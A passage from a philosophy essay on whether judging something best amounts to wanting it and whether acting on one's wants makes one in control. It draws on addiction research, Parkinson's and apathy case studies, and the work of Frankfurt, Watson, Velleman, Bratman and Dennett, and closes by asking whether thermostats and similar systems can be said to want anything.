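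A defender of the necessity claim might instead look for an implicit judgement in the salt experiments. The rat's body detects that it lacks sodium, and in the model κ rises to match, so perhaps κ is the rat's implicit judgement that salt would now be good for it. But amphetamine also raises κ, and a rat on amphetamine doesn't need more sugar. Since κ can rise whether or not the reward would benefit the rat, it is a poor candidate for a judgement about what is good for the rat.

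If Ana's mind works as the model describes, her estimate of how much leaving would benefit her could stay the same all week while the pull to leave varied with how worn out she was. Her friend could be right every day about what Ana's experience has taught her and still not know whether Ana felt any pull to leave on a particular day.

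## Patients who want without approving, or approve without being moved

Unlike the rats that climbed a barrier to reach an electrified rod, people with addictions can say whether they approve of what they pursue, and many say that they want to stop. If they mean it, they want something without judging it best, like Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, an imagined man who hates his own craving. Some people with brain damage seem to be in the opposite position, because they have lost their drive but not their understanding.

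### Wanting to stop and taking the drug

*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) argues that addicts can relapse even when they see nothing good in the drug. An addict may know that he will lose his family and his job if he takes the drug again, and may not expect to enjoy it.

Some economists and psychologists think addicts choose in the ordinary way, but with unusual desires or false beliefs. An addict might care so much more about this evening than about next year that he prefers the drug to the misery of withdrawal. He may then be doing what he judges best, given what he cares about. Or he may have underestimated how bad addiction would be. Holton and Berridge accept that ignorance often helps explain how people become addicted. But they point out that, on either explanation, people who have been through withdrawal should be the least likely to start again,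 because they no longer have withdrawal to avoid and they know what addiction is like. In fact they are much more likely to take the drug than people who never started, usually after coming across something they associate with it.

People who were once addicted may differ from those who never started in other ways, such as how much they enjoy the drug, so the comparison isn't decisive. The fact that they went through withdrawal is better evidence, because it suggests they really did want to stop. Someone who only said so to please his doctor would probably not have gone through it.

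### A sensitised system

Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiments) and Kent Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993 and restated it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). On their account, repeated bouts of drug-taking make the dopamine system more reactive in some people, and the change can last for years after they stop. Since dopamine produces incentive salience rather than pleasure, these people are drawn more and more strongly to the drug, whether or not they enjoy it more.

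The system is overactive only in bursts, when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and it reacts more strongly under stress. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until it is nearly over.

Robinson and Berridge don't claim that sensitisation explains all drug use. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs when young stop by themselves in their thirties or forties. Some of these people may never have been sensitised.

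One study followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. This is evidence that wanting can increase without an increase in liking. We can't infer from it what the drinkers thought was best for them, because a person can enjoy whisky and think it is ruining his life, or dislike running and think he ought to do more of it.

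In another study, which comes closer to Ana's situation, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any measurable effect on the heart. The users reported that both buttons gave only salt water, and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Ana's friend could say that Ana, too, is wrong about what she has been pursuing. Robinson and Berridge think that the users "wanted" the cocaine without any conscious desire for it. It is harder to say whether they also judged it better without knowing that they did.

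Holton and Berridge suggest how such a want could form without a judgement. Suppose a creature samples a food several times and keeps a running average of how much good the food does it, much as Ana's brain might keep its estimate of her job. Researchers usually treat this average as a prediction. Holton and Berridge propose that the brain could use the same calculation to set the strength of a desire directly, without forming a belief about what the food is worth. They think dopamine carries the correction each new sample makes to the average. An addictive drug raises dopamine artificially, so it strengthens the desire for it even when it does the person no good.

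On this proposal, what looked like Ana's running estimate could already be a want. Her friend would then be right that she wants to leave, but wrong to infer it from a judgement, because she need not have made one. But the proposal fits wanting food or drugs better than wanting to resign from a job. Holton and Berridge say that people also have desires that depend on their beliefs. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg may stop wanting to if she comes to think Moscow would be better. If Ana wants to leave, her want is probably more like this kind of desire, since she has never experienced leaving.

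### What critics say about craving and compulsion

Some critics doubt that craving is very important in addiction, since people sometimes relapse without feeling much of it. Robinson and Berridge agree that this happens and explain it by saying that incentive salience can work unconsciously. They also cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit rise in measures of craving and responses to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. But if relapses with and without craving both fit the theory, relapse alone is weak evidence for it. The theory needs support from cases like the two buttons, where researchers could compare what people chose with what they reported.

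Others argue that addicts' drug-taking is never compulsive, and they have good evidence that addicts respond to incentives. Holton and Berridge note that most addicts recover by their mid-thirties, often with little help, and that pilots and anaesthetists who would lose their jobs after one failed drug test are remarkably good at giving up. Addicts are not compelled in Aristotle's sense of being carried off as if by a wind.

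Robinson and Berridge accept this but think there is also "motivational compulsion", which "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it." They compare it to starvation, since starving people may turn down food once or twice, but few could do so every time. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* also argues, without relying on irresistible desires, that addictive behaviour is compulsive. The critics could reply that "compulsion" here is just a name for very strong temptation. The disagreement is then partly about words, since both sides agree that addicts can resist and often don't.

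Holton and Berridge's view is that addicts are neither compelled nor simply choosing what they think best. A person normally weighs a desire against her other desires, while an intention is what she has settled on and will act on. A craving falls between the two. It will lead the addict to take the drug unless he stops it, so he doesn't have to decide in its favour. Stopping it takes self-control, which is tiring and works less well under stress.

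An addict's judgement of his own interest can also affect his self-control, by giving him a reason to resist the craving even if the judgement does nothing to weaken it. How hard he tries depends on what else he believes. If he thinks that quitting tomorrow would be just as good, he has little reason to resist today, and if he thinks that his addiction is beyond his control, he may not try at all. So he can judge that abstaining is best and still take the drug, without being helpless.

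A craving can also be strong in more than one way. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that a desire can be strong in how it feels, in how much the person values its object, or in how far it inclines her to act. He also counts how long the desire lasts and how often it returns. For example, smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon, but the expectation may change how the desire feels without making it stronger in other ways.

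How often a craving returns may matter a great deal in addiction. Suppose a former smoker has a 99% chance of resisting each craving, independently of the others. Her chance of resisting a hundred in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she will probably relapse within those hundred cravings despite having almost complete control each time. Burdman's earlier paper, *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction* (2022), extends this kind of pluralism to control. On such a view, one relapse doesn't show that she lacked control in every respect, or that she had changed her mind about smoking.

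### Urges that begin with a prescription

Addicts have usually had years to form opinions about their drug, which makes it hard to separate what they want from what they have come to believe. Patients with Parkinson's disease are a useful comparison because some develop new urges after starting medication. The disease reduces dopamine in the brain, so doctors treat it with levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. Others take far more levodopa than prescribed, sometimes visiting several neurologists to get it. According to Robinson and Berridge, these patients don't necessarily like the medication more than other patients do.

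Estimates of how common compulsive behaviours are among Parkinson's patients vary widely. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, reports that about 45% of patients had at least one, including 23% with binge eating, 15% with compulsive shopping and 4% with pathological gambling. But when Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, interviewed 217 patients in Shanghai and had a specialist check the possible cases, they found only nine, or about 4%. What the researchers counted probably explains part of the difference. The European figure, for instance, includes "hobbyism", which some patients may not regard as a problem.

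Comparisons within a single study are more informative. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found these disorders in 12.7% of 613 Spanish patients, against 1.6% of a comparison group without Parkinson's. In Luxembourg, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found signs of them in 15.4% of patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those who weren't. Over two years, the disorders became more common among patients taking the drugs.

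The urges often fade when doctors reduce the medication. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, a review, describes lowering the dose as usually helpful. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them. That difference may understate the effect of stopping, since some people presumably stopped because they had developed a compulsion.

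These figures don't measure how many of the patients disapproved of what they were doing. A man who shops compulsively may think that he needs everything he buys. A patient who starts gambling after a change of prescription is unlikely to have learned something new about the merits of gambling, but the medication could have changed his judgement along with his desires, for instance by making him more confident that he will win.

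### Knowing and not starting

Apathy, in the medical sense, is a lasting reduction in what people do to achieve goals. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a man of 41 who had strokes on both sides of the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. He recovered physically within days, his intelligence was normal, and he was not depressed. But he had changed from outgoing to withdrawn. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook.

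Adam and colleagues tested whether rewards still affected KD. In one task he had to look at a target on the left or right as quickly as he could, and only one side paid money at any time. Healthy volunteers were 13 milliseconds faster towards the side that paid, while KD was only one millisecond faster. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, he was 27 milliseconds faster. The difference was no longer statistically significant when he came off the medication, and it returned when he took ropinirole, a dopamine agonist. While taking ropinirole he talked more freely, took an interest in what was going on around him and found a job.

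A second task rewarded people for looking at a target as soon as a light turned green. To earn the most, they had to plan the movement before the light changed and risk a small fine for moving too early. Before treatment, KD moved early on 8% of trials, compared with 42% for the volunteers. Avoiding risk could explain this result, but not his performance on the left-right task, which had no fine.

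KD seems to have known that a job or some benefit money would be good for him and still done nothing about it. However, the case report doesn't quote him saying this, and although he knew he had changed, he showed little concern about it. He may have stopped caring about his own good, or may never have thought about what was best for him.

What his case shows also depends on what an implicit judgement is. If it is a belief, KD could probably have worked out in a moment that he would be better off with the benefit money, and the strokes took away his drive but left the belief. If it is an estimate of reward, the strokes may have damaged that estimate, and he lost both the judgement and the want. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a proposal by Levy and Dubois that favours separating the judgement from the want. They suggest that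 in one form of apathy a person can still respond emotionally to a situation, but the connection between a reward and the behaviour that would bring it is weakened.

The case of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, is even more severe. His basal ganglia were damaged when his circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, report that he didn't speak or start any activity unless someone prompted him. He acknowledged that he was ill but didn't complain about it, and when the doctors asked, he said his mind was completely empty. Yet he could speak up briefly if asked.

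Patients like LD can often act for a while when someone prompts them. If asked whether eating would be good for him, LD would presumably have said yes. This would count as an implicit belief in Dennett's sense, because he could have derived it at once, but it did not move him to eat. Michael Smith could say that LD wanted to eat all along and that his injury prevented the want from showing. The prompting doesn't settle this, since LD may have acted because someone asked him to, without wanting the result.

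Levodopa did not help LD, but after three years he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the assessment at 15 months, but his problems with memory and planning had hardly changed. The tests did not measure how well he could judge his own interests, and the overdose had damaged several parts of his brain, so his case can't show exactly which mental capacities had separated from each other.

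Parkinson's patients can have either problem. Adam and colleagues mention patients who became apathetic when doctors reduced their dopamine medication after brain surgery, and who regained their motivation on ropinirole. The same class of drug gives other patients new urges. Dopamine therefore seems to affect how strongly people are moved to act, but it may do so by changing what they think worth doing.

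### The hidden judgement

Someone who believes that judging and wanting are the same state can dispute all these cases. An addict who says he wants to abstain may be saying what he thinks the clinic's staff want to hear. Or he may sincerely think at breakfast that he shouldn't drink, then sincerely change his mind in the evening, when there is a bottle in front of him, and think that one glass would be best. Case reports rarely record what a patient thought at the moment he acted. Robinson and Berridge's motivational compulsion is compatible with such a change of mind, because it "carries choice with it".

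The defender can also say that the addict has two judgements at once, a conscious one against the drug and a hidden one in its favour. The defender needn't be inventing the hidden judgement just to save the theory. Burdman notes that implicit valuations would explain how people can desire what they consciously think is bad, and some scientists have a theory of how such a valuation might arise in addiction. They think a surge of dopamine signals that the drug was better than expected, which leaves the addict with an exaggerated memory of its benefits. At some level, then, he believes the drug will be good. The defender could similarly say that KD may have had a hidden judgement that setting up his music system wasn't worth the effort.

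If the only evidence for the hidden judgement is what the person pursues, nothing he does could count against it, so we would need another way to measure it. Researchers could ask an addict to bet on how good the next dose will feel, see how disappointed he is when it is weak, or have him choose now what he will receive next month. If seeing a cue increases his craving but changes none of these measures, that would be evidence against a hidden judgement. The case for one would be much stronger if the measures all rose with the craving.

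Holton and Berridge describe an experiment by Cindy Wyvell that comes close to this. Rats on amphetamine pressed a lever more than four times as often while they could hear a sound they associated with sugar. Without the sound, the drug did not make them press more, so it had apparently not raised their general expectations of sugar. The sound told the rats nothing new about how good sugar was. The defender could still say that it briefly raised a hidden estimate, but an estimate that changes without new information about its object is hard to distinguish from the pull it is supposed to explain.

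Parkinson's patients would allow a better test, because they can answer questions and their doctors sometimes have to change their medication anyway. Researchers could ask a patient who gambles compulsively how likely he is to win, whether gambling is good for him and how much he would set aside for it next month. They could then repeat the questions after the doctor lowers the dose. If his urge to gamble faded but his answers stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the urge had been a judgement about what was best for him.

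## Whether a definition of wanting settles who is in control

Suppose Ana does let the deadline for renewing her contract pass. The form lay under a pile of invoices for three weeks, and she says she forgot it. Her friend, who thinks Ana wanted to leave, may be tempted to add that she was in control of what happened, since she got what she wanted and nobody made her do it. The argument would go like this:

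1. An agent wants whatever its mind has settled is best for it.
2. An agent does what it most wants to do.
3. An agent that does what it most wants to do is in control of what it does.

So if Ana's implicit judgement leads her to let the deadline pass, she is in control of letting it pass. The depressed person who judges that a walk is best for her but doesn't want one counts against the first premise. But Ana's friend could drop that premise and start from the claim that Ana wants to leave, so the other two premises matter more here.

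### Doing what one most wants

In the behavioural sense of wanting, a person most wants to do whatever she does voluntarily, so the second premise is true by definition but explains very little. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that if we measure a desire's strength by whether the person acts on it, we can't explain her action by saying that the desire was her strongest.

On this reading, the third premise also implies that everyone who acts intentionally is in control. Yet we often say that someone acting from a phobia or an addiction is not in control, even though she knows what she is doing and means to do it. If being free is just being able to do what one wants, then her doing it shows that she was free to do it. Watson thinks a theory of free action has to let us ask whether she acted freely.

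The second premise is more informative if desires have a strength that we can identify apart from what people do. Burdman adopts Alfred Mele's suggestion that the motivational strength of a desire is its causal power to make the person try to satisfy it. If lightning left a man permanently unable to attempt anything, there would still be a fact about which of his desires had been stronger. Philosophers sometimes use the name "law of desire" for the claim that people who act at all pursue the stronger of two conflicting desires, other things being equal. But on this reading there is less reason to believe the third premise, because the most powerful cause at work in a person might be panic.

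Causal power is only one of the kinds of strength that Burdman distinguishes, and he argues that none of them is the real measure of a desire's strength. In an example he takes from Mele, a psychiatrist is sexually attracted to a patient but thinks acting on the attraction would be wrong and might damage her career. She may feel the attraction more intensely than her desire to do the right thing and still be more inclined to do the right thing. If she keeps her distance, she acts against what she most wants in one sense, yet most of us would say she was in control. Other desires recur often without leading to action. Someone who badly wants a war to end may think about it all day but feel no inclination to act, because he believes nothing he does will help.

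"Ana did what she most wanted" could therefore be true by one measure and false by another. She rarely thinks of leaving, so if we go by how often a desire recurs, she may want to finish the month's accounts far more. Burdman thinks we choose between the measures on practical grounds. Here we would have to choose the measure on which acting on one's strongest desire amounts to being in control, which would require already having a theory of control.

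### The addict who wants his craving to lose

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that the freedom of a person's will depends on wants about wants. He imagined two addicts in the same physical condition, both of whom always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition. He calls the other addict a wanton. The wanton may have the same two conflicting desires, and he may be very clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire moves him.

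Wanting to have a desire is not enough for a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He wants the craving but doesn't want to take the drug, and he may arrange things so that he can't.

On Frankfurt's view, a person's will is free when she can have the will she wants. The unwilling addict can't have the will he wants. Frankfurt accepts that the craving is literally the addict's own desire, but the addict can also intelligibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

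This is a problem for the third premise of the argument about Ana. The two addicts may want the drug equally, and their wants may respond to the same cues and combine with the same beliefs to produce the same behaviour. A definition based only on how a want leads to action will not distinguish between them, even though only one of them has a second want about the first.

Ana's judgement is about leaving, not her own motives. As far as we know, she has never wanted the judgement to move her to act, or wanted it not to. Here she is more like the wanton than the unwilling addict. Frankfurt allows that ordinary adults may sometimes act wantonly. The wanton addict, according to Frankfurt, lacks freedom of the will by default, because he has no view about his will for it to conflict with.

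A person can also have doubts about a second-order volition. The addict might suspect that he hates his craving only because his father would have hated it, and he might want to mind it less. There could be a third level of wants, or a fourth. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of his desires, after which questions about higher levels no longer arise. But if this identification is another want, the addict could have doubts about that too, and if it is something else, we need to know what it is.

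In 1992 Frankfurt suggested that the person need only be satisfied with how things stand, meaning that she has no tendency to change them. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, objected that exhaustion or depression could also remove that tendency, and someone too tired to object to her desires is not obviously in control of them.

### Valuing instead of wanting to want

Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more wants, so adding them to a conflict doesn't make any of the wants more truly the person's own. He thinks control depends on valuing. "What she most wants" can mean either what she most strongly desires or what she most values, and in Watson's view an action is unfree when the person's own motives prevent her from getting what she most values.

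A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no value at all in the injury, not even a value that other considerations outweigh. Watson thinks people can also see no value in satisfying a lasting desire. He compares two men who object to acting on their sexual desires. One has decided that celibacy will be the most fulfilling life for him, but he still counts going without sex as a loss, though perhaps a small one. The other believes his desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in going without sex.

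The two men may desire exactly the same things. According to Watson, whether a want expresses someone's values depends on where it comes from and how it fits in with her other wants and aims, rather than on what it is a want for. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because eating is pleasant or because she wants to be well nourished. If we know only that she wants to eat, we don't know whether she values eating.

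Watson also accepts something close to the first premise, since he holds that to think a thing good is already to desire it. But he denies the converse, because hunger, anger and fear produce desires that don't depend on what the person thinks good. So someone can agree with Ana's friend that judging is a way of wanting and still deny that Ana was in control.

If Ana's judgement is a belief that leaving is worth doing, it probably counts as valuing. If it is a running estimate of reward, it is more like an appetite, because it would keep changing with each week's headaches, whatever she thought worthwhile. Suppose she most values keeping her promise to stay until the audit. Then the missed deadline was a defeat for her on Watson's view, even if it was the best thing that could have happened to her.

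Watson says in a footnote that his distinction is not enough to separate weakness of will from compulsion, so it can't be used on its own to distinguish the dieter from the unwilling addict. In 1987 he also conceded that he had tied free action too closely to judgement. People can throw themselves into something because it is fun, without thinking it the best thing to do, and they don't seem to be struggling against an alien force.

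In 1989 David Lewis proposed that to value something is to want to want it. A thoughtful addict may want his high but hate wanting it, and Lewis concluded that such a person does not value the high. On this proposal, Watson's distinction fits within a functional theory of mind without a separate faculty of valuing, because a definition of wanting already covers wants about wants. Frankfurt's doctor looks like a counterexample, since he wants to want the drug but sees no value in taking it. Lewis could exclude him by counting only desires that someone wants to have for their own sake, because the doctor wants the desire for what it would teach him.

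Even if the proposal works, applying the definition to the addict gives us only a list of his wants. To settle who is in control, we also have to know which of those wants are about his other wants, and which ones he acts on.

### The climber who let go

Donald Davidson gave an example in 1973 in which a want causes what would satisfy it, but the person doesn't do it intentionally. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be rid of them by loosening his grip. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls.

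Stampe's nervous tennis player is a similar case, but there we could reply that a belief about double faults is not a want. That reply doesn't work for the climber, because he does want to be rid of the weight. The problem is how that want causes his hands to move. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a want to cause an action.

Other philosophers have proposed that the movement must respond to the person's aims and to what he learns as he acts. A climber who was letting go on purpose might stop if he heard that rescuers were seconds away, and he would adjust his fingers if the rope caught on his glove. The nervous climber's hands would have opened anyway. But this condition may not be quite enough. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce the matching movements. The movements vary with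 the man's intentions as required, but it is doubtful whether he is making them.

A person can also be in control without doing anything at the time. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with the speed and direction, so he doesn't intervene. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready to step in if something goes wrong.

This matters for Ana, who only left a form where it was. Perhaps her desire to leave made her so anxious about her contract that she couldn't look at the pile of papers, and she would have missed the deadline even if she had heard that the other hospital had stopped hiring. Or perhaps that news would have made her dig out the form at once. Her want and its result could be the same in both cases, but only in the second is she like the driver.

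Michael Smith's dispositional definition can accommodate this difference. Smith can say that the climber was disposed to do what he believed would rid him of the weight, but wasn't exercising this disposition when his hands opened. We could still know that the climber had the disposition, and so the want, without knowing whether he was exercising it.

### Where the agent comes in

The standard explanation of action is that a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a bodily movement. In another paper of 1992, Velleman argued that this account leaves out the agent, even when the causes operate as they should, because it describes events inside a person but nothing that the person does. John McDowell calls the picture of desire as the source of action "hydraulic", a word Lauria and Deonna also use.

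Velleman's example is close to Ana's case. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's casual remarks provoke him, his replies become sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had led him, without his noticing, to resolve to end the friendship, and that this was why his remarks were so hurtful. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused his behaviour. Yet he may reasonably think that the decision came about in him, and that he neither made it nor carried it out. If so, Ana's friend could be right about everything that went on in Ana's mind and still be wrong to say that Ana decided to leave.

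Velleman looked for a mental state that does the agent's job of considering her motives and backing some of them, instead of concluding that functional theories of mind must fail. His candidate is a desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire adds its own force to whichever motives seem to provide the strongest reasons, so a motive that would have lost on its own can win.

Watson's complaint about second-order volitions, that they are just more wants, also seems to apply to the desire to act in accordance with reasons. But which motive this desire favours depends on how good the reasons for each one are, so it doesn't compete with them in the ordinary way. It is also hard to disown. A person can ask whether she should act on a craving without acting on it, but if she asks whether she should act in accordance with reasons, she is already looking for reasons, and so acting on the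 desire she is questioning.

Bratman adds intentions, which he holds differ from strong desires in the role they play. Someone who plans to leave treats the question of whether to leave as settled unless something important changes. She also starts to work out how to leave, and stops considering options that don't fit the plan. Some plans are general policies, and some of these are about the person's own desires. A man might have a policy of giving his wish for revenge no weight when he decides what to do. Bratman thinks such policies can represent a person's own standpoint because they help connect the person's actions over time.

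Ana doesn't seem to have a plan. She keeps her savings within reach, but that would suit many futures, and if her manager asked her to run next year's audit, she might say yes. On Bratman's account, her want lacks her authority, however strongly it moves her. As a general account of control, this would be too demanding, since someone who jumps into a pond after a drowning child may have no relevant plan or policy. But Bratman is describing a particularly full kind of self-government, so he can allow that someone without such a plan or policy is in control in a weaker sense.

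We also shouldn't infer that Ana lacked control just because she hadn't noticed what she wanted. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 1990 that desires often work in the background of deliberation. A desire is in the background when it helps to explain a decision, and in the foreground when the person treats having it as a reason. Suppose a woman stops to help a stranger pick up his shopping. She thinks about the oranges rolling into the road, and doesn't reason that helping would satisfy one of her desires. Her desire to help still explains why the oranges matter to her, and nobody would say that she lacked control.

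But the woman could tell us about the oranges if we asked why she stopped, whereas Ana says she forgot the form. If Ana later said that she couldn't have faced another year, and wasn't just guessing, that would be some evidence that her want had been working in the background in the usual way.

### Wants that somebody else put there

Someone else could also change Ana's estimate of her job. A bad week can lower her estimate for staying from 5 to 4. Suppose instead that a colleague who hopes to get her job pays a technician to alter her brain overnight, setting the estimate directly to 4. Other things being equal, she will be just as ready to leave the next day as she would have been after the bad week. By Smith's definition, her desire to leave is equally strong in both cases. If doing what she most wants were enough for control, she would also be equally in control in both.

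Even without a technician, the colleague could get her to leave by passing her the most tedious invoices for months, hiding the letters of thanks and letting her learn from the result. Her estimate would then be accurate about what her weeks had been like, but he would still have arranged for her to leave.

Purpose-based definitions take some history into account, because a state's purpose depends on how the mechanism behind it came about. A defender of Ruth Millikan's view might say that the number the technician put in is not yet a want, because the learning mechanism didn't produce it. But the mechanism did produce the estimate that followed months of tedious invoices, so that estimate would count as a want. The source of a state's purpose may therefore have little to do with whether another person is steering the agent.

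Adding more structure to the agent doesn't remove the difficulty. In 1995 Mele imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values hard work. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. The dean wants her to be more productive and hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and we can suppose that she approves of her motives and has plans and policies to match. She seems to pass the tests that Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman propose.

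Many people would say that Beth is less in control of her life than Ann. If they are right, control depends partly on how a person came to be as she is. Frankfurt disagreed. He held that if someone identifies with the desires that move her, it doesn't matter how she acquired them. One point in his favour is that nobody chooses the parents and teachers they get their first values from. But a good upbringing leaves a child able to reconsider those values, an ability the brainwashers may have taken from Beth.

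If history does matter, presumably only the actual history does. Greenspan describes Frankfurt's argument that a person can be morally responsible even if he couldn't have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's examples, someone decides for his own reasons, unaware that other causes would have had the same effect anyway. Suppose the technician was standing by but never had to touch Ana's brain, because her bad weeks had already lowered the estimate. His presence would not seem to make her any less in control, even though she was bound to end up with the same estimate.

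### Whether there are "true" desires

Calling a want implanted suggests that other wants are truly one's own. In the online essay *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2026), Byrnes argues that the ordinary idea of a "true" desire misdescribes the brain. People imagine that such a desire begins in the self, with no earlier cause. If they learn that they want food because an empty stomach has released the hormone ghrelin, which acts on cells in the hypothalamus, they may feel that the hormone is controlling them. But Byrnes says that a desire for truth or justice also depends on cells in the hypothalamus, probably only a centimetre or two away, which affect motivation in a fundamentally similar way. If having such a cause prevented a desire from being ours, we would have no desires of our own.

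Byrnes proposes talking about thoughts and their "valence", roughly how motivating or off-putting they are. In one of his examples, a person lying in bed says that she wants to get up but can't because the pillow is so soft. On his description, thoughts about herself getting up have positive valence, and so do thoughts about the feel of the pillow. Because the first thoughts are about herself, she attributes them to her self and says she wants to get up. The appeal of the pillow seems to her like an outside force. This might also explain why the unwilling addict feels that an alien force moves him.

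Byrnes distinguishes implicit and explicit desires in the same way. "Being inside is nice" expresses the appeal of a place, whereas "I want to be inside" expresses the appeal of thoughts about oneself being there. Ana may find the idea of other workplaces pleasant without ever thinking of herself as going to one. She would then have an implicit desire but no explicit one, which would explain why she can sincerely say she has never wanted to leave, and why the missed deadline feels like an accident to her.

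Byrnes also argues that people's ideas about who is in charge affect what they do less than we would expect. Some experienced meditators report having no sense of agency and feel that life is unfolding by itself, but many of them still energetically write books or try to get tenure. He thinks people obey a hypnotist for much the same reason they follow the instructions of anyone they admire and trust. These are interpretations of people's reports and not measurements of control, but they give some reason to doubt that feeling in control is a good guide to being in control.

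The argument about ghrelin counts against the idea that a desire is truly ours only if nothing caused it, but the accounts of control discussed here don't depend on that idea. Watson, for example, says that the difference between free and unfree actions, as we normally recognise it, has nothing to do with whether determinism is true. Byrnes's own description of the person in bed also leaves open most questions about control, such as whether her thoughts about getting up can change what she does and whether somebody else put them there. He would just want us to answer them without mentioning a self that does the wanting.

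### What the definition leaves open

If we know enough about Ana's mind, we can use a definition of wanting to determine whether she wanted to leave. This matters because if missing the deadline served nothing she wanted, she probably just forgot the form. We need more facts to answer other questions about the deadline.

| Question | Does a definition of wanting answer it? | What else we would need to know |
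|---|---|---|
| Did Ana want to leave more than she wanted to stay? | Only if it includes a measure of strength | Which kind of strength matters for control |
| Was she guiding events, like the coasting driver? | No | Whether she would have found the form if the other hospital had stopped hiring |
| Did she stand behind the want? | No | What she values, and what she wants to be moved by |
| Had she settled on leaving? | No | Her plans and policies |
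| Was somebody else steering her? | No | How she came to have the want |

The answers can conflict. Ana might have been ready to find the form if circumstances changed, but also horrified to learn what she was doing. She would then have had the driver's kind of control over the deadline but, like the unwilling addict, lacked another kind, so there would be no simple answer to whether she was in control.

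Most of the facts in the last column are about what Ana's states do and how they are connected. A functional theory of her whole mind could therefore include them, even though a definition of one state does not. The likely exception is how she came to have the want, because Ann's and Beth's minds could be organised in the same way and differ only in their pasts.

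## Thermostats, learning programs and language agents

A functional definition of wanting applies to anything whose states play the right role, alive or not, so it may apply to too many things. A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. People casually say that the thermostat wants to keep the room at 70°F, but few think it really wants anything. A definition that implies it does is probably incomplete.

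### Dennett's case for the thermostat

Daniel Dennett accepts the implication, up to a point. In *True Believers* (1981) he describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it doesn't want to lose its rook, and that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

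One of his rules for working out what a thing wants, which he regards as trivial, is to "attribute desires for those things a system believes to be good for it". By this rule, Ana's friend can infer a want directly from Ana's judgement. But the interpretation also has to predict what Ana does, and if she turned down every chance to leave, a different set of desires would predict her behaviour better. The rule doesn't help with the thermostat, which has no beliefs about its own good, so we have to infer what it wants from its purpose.

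An obvious objection is that the same method works on a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. But an engineer who understands the thermostat could say the same about its wants, and sufficiently clever Martians could say the same about human wants.

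Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This reply is good when applied to stockbrokers but much weaker when applied to the thermostat, because the thermostat has only one way to warm a room.

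### What would exclude it

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that we may explain behaviour by wants only when this unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. Imagine a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Saying that it wants food adds nothing to that description. Now suppose another animal responds to many different sights and smells with many different movements, which have in common only that they tend to get it food. Saying that this animal wants food adds information that no list of triggers would provide. Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree, but the thermostat is at the bottom of the scale with the sea creature.

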